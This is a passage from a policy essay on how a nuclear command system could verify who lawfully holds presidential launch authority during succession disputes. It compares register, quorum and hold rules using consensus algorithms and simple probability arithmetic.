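The rule also depends on whoever switches the codes on and off. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* (2020) explains that the vice president carries a card that would become active if he or she became president. Technicians can schedule the switch for an inauguration, but not for a death or a cabinet vote. Someone has to tell them that the president has changed, so even a code-based system needs some kind of register.

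*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing military AI under Australian law, gives an example of a formal register, though it does not cover nuclear command. Each AI capability would have an entry naming the officer accountable for it and the limits of that officer's authority. Responsibility would pass to another officer through a recorded amendment to the entry. Officers who delegated authority would issue a digital credential with limits, so that nobody down the chain could do more than the person above had allowed.

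A register of who holds the president's powers could work in a similar way. Each entry would give a name, a time, the legal ground for the change and the digital signatures of the officials who reported it. The command center would verify a caller's code and then check that the latest entry names the caller. A president who had lost the powers of the office an hour earlier would fail the second check even if nobody had canceled the president's code card.

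The United States already has something close to a register. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) continuously tracks the people in the line of succession. In an emergency, it would go down the list to the next person able to serve, and the command center would accept a launch order only from the person it knew to be president. WHEC's *From Cabinet secretary to doomsday president* dates FEMA's responsibility for succession to April 1980. Yet when Reagan was shot almost a year later, officials in the Situation Room still argued about who was in command.

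Tracking leaders helps when some are dead or missing, but it cannot determine whether an unconscious president still holds launch authority, or whether enough cabinet secretaries have signed a valid declaration that the president is unable to serve.

A register also depends on people to keep it accurate. In January 2024 the Pentagon's notices left out that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin was in the hospital. A president might also deliberately keep an entry out. Rudesill (2021), in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, argues that Congress should set the procedure for nuclear decisions by law, because presidents can waive rules they impose on themselves. Rudesill is concerned with deliberation before a launch, but the argument applies equally to a register, which would fail when it was most needed if the president could order the registrar to ignore a declaration of inability.

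### Numbered terms

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which a group of servers has to agree on one leader even though some may crash and messages may arrive late. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a widely taught solution.

Raft divides time into numbered terms. The leader sends the other servers regular messages to show that it is still running. If a server receives nothing for a set time, it raises the term number by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each server can vote for only one candidate per term, and a candidate needs a majority of all the servers, including any that have crashed. Because any two majorities share at least one server, a term can never have two leaders.

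If no candidate gets a majority, the term ends without a leader and another election follows. To make repeated split votes unlikely, each server waits a random time, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, before starting another election.

A former leader may come back online without any sign that another server has taken over. Every message therefore carries its sender's term number, and servers reject messages with a lower number than their own. When the former leader receives a higher number, it steps down.

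Numbered terms would suit a register of launch authority, although no source proposes them for that. Each lawful change in who holds the president's powers would raise the number by one, and every order would carry the current number. On the day of Reagan's operation in 1985, his orders would have carried the number 1 until he signed over his powers, Vice President Bush's would have carried 2, and Reagan's would have carried 3 after he resumed them that evening. An order marked 1 that arrived in the afternoon would have failed, even with a valid code. Each number would need a signed entry in the register, since otherwise a rival could make up a higher one.

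Raft's voting is harder to apply here because a server becomes leader when the others vote for it, but officials do not make someone president by recognizing them. Ongaro and Ousterhout also assume that a faulty server stops working, whereas a faulty official might lie or support both sides.

Raft's designers first tried a system closer to American succession law, in which every server had a rank and lower-ranked candidates gave way to higher-ranked ones. If a high-ranked server failed, a lower-ranked one might have to stand again, but doing so too soon could set back the election. A treasury secretary who cannot tell whether a missing secretary of state will turn up has much the same difficulty. Each fix exposed new problems, and the designers eventually dropped the ranks and had each server wait a random time before standing. Congress could not do the same, because random delays work only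 when it doesn't matter which candidate wins.

### When command posts lose contact

An attack could destroy a register kept in only one building, so the system would need copies, perhaps one in the National Military Command Center and another aboard an airborne command post. The copies would have to agree, but the system could not guarantee this if communications between them failed.

In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), Gilbert and Lynch proved that no system can guarantee both consistency and availability on a network that can lose messages. Consistency means that every answer reflects the latest completed change, and availability means that every working computer answers every request.

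In their argument, the computers are divided into two groups and every message between the groups is lost. Someone records a change in one group, and someone then asks the other group for the current value. The second group has received nothing, so it is in the same state as if there had been no change. Availability requires it to answer, and it can only give the old value, which is now wrong.

Suppose the Pentagon and an aircraft each hold a copy of the register that names who has launch authority. The link between them fails at 3 p.m., just as the Pentagon's copy records that the vice president has become acting president. At 3:05 the president calls the aircraft, where the register still has the president's name. If the system accepts the call, it obeys someone who no longer has launch authority. If it refuses calls whenever the link is down, then on another day it will refuse a president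 who still has that authority. More copies or better encryption cannot remove this choice.

Giving every computer a timer helps somewhat. Gilbert and Lynch prove that the result holds even then, but a computer with a timer can at least detect that a reply is overdue and that its local record may be out of date. They also describe a design in which a central computer numbers each change and, once messages get through again, updates every copy within a fixed time.

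An old record of who holds launch authority creates another form of the always/never problem, the conflict between ensuring that valid launch orders always work and that invalid ones never do. Answering from the old record could let through an order from someone who no longer holds authority, while refusing to answer could block a valid order. Designers could have the system use an old record during a confirmed attack and refuse at other times. That might be the best compromise available, but the check would then be weakest when a mistake could do the most damage.

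### How many officials should have to agree

Asking several officials would make the system less dependent on one registrar. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, almost all nuclear-armed countries claim to have some version of a two-person rule, though the details are often unclear. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants two other officials, preferably the next two in the line of succession, to agree to any presidential launch order. Either could veto an order because it was illegal or unwise, or because the president seemed mentally unfit. The Arms Control Association describes a similar option in which the president, vice president and speaker of the House would all have to agree.

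Those proposals are about approving an order. Under the quorum rule, officials vote only on who holds the president's powers at that moment. No source proposes a separate vote on that question.

The quorum, meaning the number of confirmations required, has to be more than half of the officials, or two claimants could both win. With five officials and a quorum of two, two could endorse the president and two the vice president, and the system would accept both. With a quorum of three, two winners would need six endorsements, and there are only five. The launch crews' two-of-five rule avoids this problem because the crews vote on a single order.

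A quorum prevents the system from accepting two rival claimants only if each official endorses just one. If the quorum is three out of five officials, a single official who endorsed both claimants could give both a quorum. If it is four, at least three officials would have to endorse both, because any two groups of four out of five share at least three members.

A higher quorum is also easier to block. Suppose that a false claimant calls, and that each of the five officials has a 0.05 chance of wrongly endorsing the caller, independently of the others. With a quorum of three, the chance that the system accepts the false claimant is the chance that three, four or five officials are wrong:

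10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%.

The 10 and the 5 are the number of ways to pick three or four officials out of five.

Now treat the other risk separately. Suppose the caller is the true office-holder and every official would confirm it, but each has a 0.2 chance of being out of reach. A quorum of three fails if at least three are out of reach:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058, or about 5.8%.

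| Quorum | Chance of accepting a false claimant | Chance of blocking the true office-holder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 67% |

The two error rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. Raising the quorum from three to four makes false acceptance almost 40 times less likely and blocking more than four times as likely. A quorum of three looks like a reasonable compromise in peacetime, but its 5.8% chance of leaving nobody able to order a response might be too high during an attack.

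The low rates of false acceptance also depend on the officials making mistakes independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a false report of the president's death convinces all five. The chance of accepting a false claimant rises to about 1.1% with a quorum of three and 1.0% with a quorum of four. The higher quorum makes almost no difference because a report that convinces all five officials satisfies either quorum.

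Officials can share the same mistake about succession. In March 1964, Lyndon Johnson and the Joint Chiefs apparently overlooked the speaker's place in the line of succession, so asking more people in that room would not have helped. Officials can also become unreachable together. If there is a 10% chance that one attack cuts off all five officials, a quorum of three fails about 15% of the time.

Designers could reduce shared errors by choosing officials who see different evidence. One might work in the congressional office that receives a declaration of inability, another might be a doctor with the president, and a third might travel with the vice president. For the same reason, the military wants both infrared and radar evidence of a missile attack.

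The officials who confirm who holds launch authority should not be claiming it themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists prefers people next in the line of succession, partly because the president cannot fire the vice president or the leaders of Congress. That is a good reason to let them approve launch orders, but a vice president who claims to be acting president is not a neutral witness to that claim.

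The Union of Concerned Scientists would also drop the extra approvals after a nuclear attack if FEMA could not reach both officials quickly. The president could then decide with one other person, or alone. Lowering the quorum this way would be dangerous if the officials' job were to identify the president. Suppose three of the five officials are in contact with the vice president and the other two with the president, and neither group can reach the other. If a majority of the officials who can still reach each other is enough, each group can endorse a different person. With a fixed quorum of three, only the larger group can endorse anyone.

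### Betts and Waxman's two certificates

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, by Columbia University professors Betts and Waxman (2017), is the best-known proposal for adding officials to the launch process. It would require two certifications before the first use of nuclear weapons. The defense secretary or a designee would certify that the order was valid, meaning that it definitely came from the commander in chief. The attorney general or a designee would certify that it was legal. Neither would be necessary if the country was under enemy attack.

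They wanted to prevent a president from starting a nuclear war without proper advice, and to prevent officers from refusing a proper order because they doubted it. The certificates would also guard against hackers or an unstable aide with the satchel. This would be a real change, because the defense secretary does not currently confirm launch orders, although many people believe otherwise, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

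The validity certificate comes close to checking whether the person giving the order is entitled to give it, because the defense secretary could hardly certify that an order came from the commander in chief without deciding who that was. But Betts and Waxman do not discuss rival claimants, and their two officials would be poorly placed to choose between them because both have a vote on whether the president is unable to serve. A defense secretary who had just signed a declaration that the president was unable to serve would then have to decide whether the president still had launch authority.

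The exemption for enemy attack is also a problem because, as Knight-Boyle points out, someone would have to decide whether an attack was under way, and arguing about it could delay the order or confuse the chain of command. A claimant who wanted to avoid the certificates could insist that missiles were coming.

Knight-Boyle also objects that the certificates would in practice give unelected officials a veto over the president. Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced*, replies that the secretary would only authenticate the order and the attorney general would only confirm its legality, so both might certify an order they considered unwise. Singh describes the officials' duties correctly, but Knight-Boyle is right about the rule's effect, because either official could stop an order by refusing to sign for any reason.

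Singh supports the certificates despite several weaknesses. If an official refused, the president would have to back down or fire that person during a crisis. Presidents might appoint loyalists to the two posts in advance. They could also cancel the requirement if it rested on an executive order, or ignore a law they thought unconstitutional. Singh accepts these risks because a political crisis would be far better than an unjustified nuclear strike.

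In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, Whitlark (2019) opposes any added step in the launch process, arguing that delay would weaken deterrence and that an enemy who doubted whether American weapons would work when needed might attack first. Whitlark would prefer that the defense secretary and attorney general discuss possible uses of nuclear weapons with Congress in peacetime. The objection is weaker against two certificates than against a vote in Congress, since the certificates would not apply during an attack. Singh thinks the delay might matter only for a strike meant to stop an enemy about to launch.

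Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill in May 2025 that would have the defense secretary certify both the validity and the legality of a first strike, according to Knight-Boyle. That would be quicker, but one presidential appointee would be responsible for both checks.

### The confidence needed to obey

No rule will establish with certainty that a caller holds launch authority, so a designer has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let p be the probability that the caller holds it, C the harm of obeying a false claimant, and B the harm of refusing a true one.

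The expected harm of obeying is (1 − p) × C, because obeying is a mistake only if the claim is false. The expected harm of refusing is p × B. Obeying is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

If the two harms, B and C, are equal, the system should obey once the claim is more likely true than false. If C is ten times B, it needs to be about 91% confident, and if C is 99 times B, it needs to be 99% confident. Whenever C is larger than B, the threshold is above 50%, so two rivals cannot both pass, because their chances of being the rightful office-holder cannot add up to more than 100%.

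Submarines reduce B, the harm of refusing a launch order from the true president. If a country could respond only with land-based missiles, and an attack would destroy them in ten minutes, refusing the order could leave it unable to retaliate. Submarines at sea would probably survive and could fire hours later. Suppose B would otherwise equal the harm of obeying an impostor, and submarines cut it to a tenth of that. The required confidence that the order comes from the true president then rises from 50% to 91%, and the officers can spend longer checking.

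Knight-Boyle quotes the former defense secretary William Perry and the arms control specialist Tom Collina, who argue that deterrence does not require an immediate response. Greg Weaver, the former nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that sending more submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert during a crisis would allow many more weapons to survive an attack. But an enemy might mistake those steps for preparations to strike first.

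If no attack is coming, B may be small even without submarines. Rudesill thinks a decision to use nuclear weapons today would probably look more like the planning of the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden than the surprise attack planners feared in the Cold War.

But submarines reduce only the harm from a delay, and they do not help if nobody with launch authority ever gets through. American crews now depend on codes from outside the submarine, so someone ashore or in the air still has to accept a president's order and send the codes. If nobody able to do that remained by the time a dispute was settled, refusing the true president would be as harmful as it would be without submarines.

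The formula also needs values for B and C, which are political judgments about how bad it would be to start a nuclear war by mistake or to fail to respond to a nuclear attack. Whoever set them would in effect be making launch policy, so engineers should not choose them alone.

### Holding orders while people decide

Under the hold rule, the system should obey neither claimant if neither reaches the required confidence. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes something similar for military AI in general. Its proposal would automatically send unclear or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review and prevent a model's output from directly triggering the use of force. The proposal does not deal with nuclear command, where a dispute over the presidency has no obvious higher level of review. The designers would have to name the people who would decide and make sure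 none of them was a claimant.

A hold would give an enemy who knew about it more reason to kill the president or help a false claimant, because a disputed presidency would freeze American nuclear forces. Whitlark's argument about deterrence is also stronger against a hold than against the two certificates, because a hold would apply during an attack. A politician who was losing a dispute could also prolong it to keep the winner from giving orders.

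Designers could limit this by allowing a hold only when legal documents supported both sides, such as a cabinet declaration and the president's written denial. A phone call would not be enough. They could also set a time limit on the hold, but the system would then need a default for when time ran out. Defaulting to the president would reward a president who refused to give way, while defaulting to the vice president would make a cabinet takeover easier. The usual reading of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment supports the vice president during the four days after a denial, so defaulting to the vice president would be more defensible for those days.

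The best answer to the objection is to ensure that a successor outside Washington would survive and could reach the submarines. An enemy would then gain less from causing a dispute. Without such a successor, a hold during a real attack would be too dangerous.

A hold on every order would also stop a claimant from calling off an attack. It would be safer to require strong proof for a launch but let either claimant cancel one. A false cancellation could do great harm in a real war, but submarines could still fire later, whereas nobody can recall a launched missile.

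### The four rules in two cases

The table applies each rule to the afternoon Reagan was in surgery and to the four days after a president denies a declaration of inability.

| Rule | Reagan under anesthetic, 1981 | Section 4 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Accepts nobody, unless someone else has found Reagan's card and can pass as him | Accepts the president, the vice president or both, depending on whose codes work |
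| Register | Rejects Haig and Weinberger, but lists Reagan, who cannot give an order | Accepts whomever the registrar has listed |
| Quorum | Might wrongly accept Weinberger | Accepts the vice president if enough officials share the usual reading of the law |
| Hold | Stops all orders if officials treat the Haig–Weinberger argument as a dispute | Stops all orders, possibly for 27 days |

While Reagan was unconscious in 1981, an accurate register would have correctly named him as the holder of launch authority, but nobody could have used it to order a launch. A quorum of officials might have named the wrong person, because Reagan's counselor and his deputy press secretary both spoke as though command could pass to the defense secretary. Only Bush and a majority of the cabinet could have transferred authority to someone who was awake, and no rule for checking orders could have done this for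 them. The system would therefore have been most useful if it had warned that the president could not respond.

In a Section 4 contest, the register and quorum rules would work fairly well if everyone had settled the four-day question beforehand. The Justice Department could publish an opinion on it while no president's fitness was in doubt. The opinion would not bind Congress or the courts, but it would give the registrar and the officials the same starting point. A hold would be the worst choice if it lasted until Congress voted, but it is more useful for an hour or two while people check the signatures on a declaration.

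### Recording a decision and making one

Under *Law at the Speed of AI*, a transfer of responsibility takes effect when it is recorded as an amendment to the register. That is reasonable for a defense ministry, which controls its own delegations. But a vice president becomes president at the moment of the president's death, even if nobody updates the register for another hour, so the entry is only evidence of the change. If a system treated the entry as the change itself, a slow or disloyal registrar could keep launch authority from the person who legally had it.

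Numbered terms raise the same difficulty in a Section 4 contest. The vice president and cabinet send their declaration, and the number goes from 1 to 2. Then the president denies being unable to serve. A programmer has to decide whether the denial starts term 3, with the president back in power, or leaves the vice president in charge under term 2. Most specialists would choose term 2, but no court has ruled on it. The software would apply the programmer's choice in every future contest, and the officers using it might not know that anyone disagreed.

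A more modest register would record who sent each document, when they sent it and who agreed to it. It would flag any acting secretaries whose votes were in doubt and mark the result as disputed when the law was unclear. Officers would have the evidence within seconds but would still have to interpret it.

Sometimes there is no legal decision to record. For example, the law does not provide for a disabled vice president, a gap that *Presidential inability* (Feerick, 2016) examines. If the president were also unconscious, a register could include doctors' reports on both of them but no valid declaration. Five officials might agree that the speaker should take over, and officers might be right to listen to them in an emergency. But an engineer who programmed the system to accept their vote would be creating a succession rule that Congress never passed.
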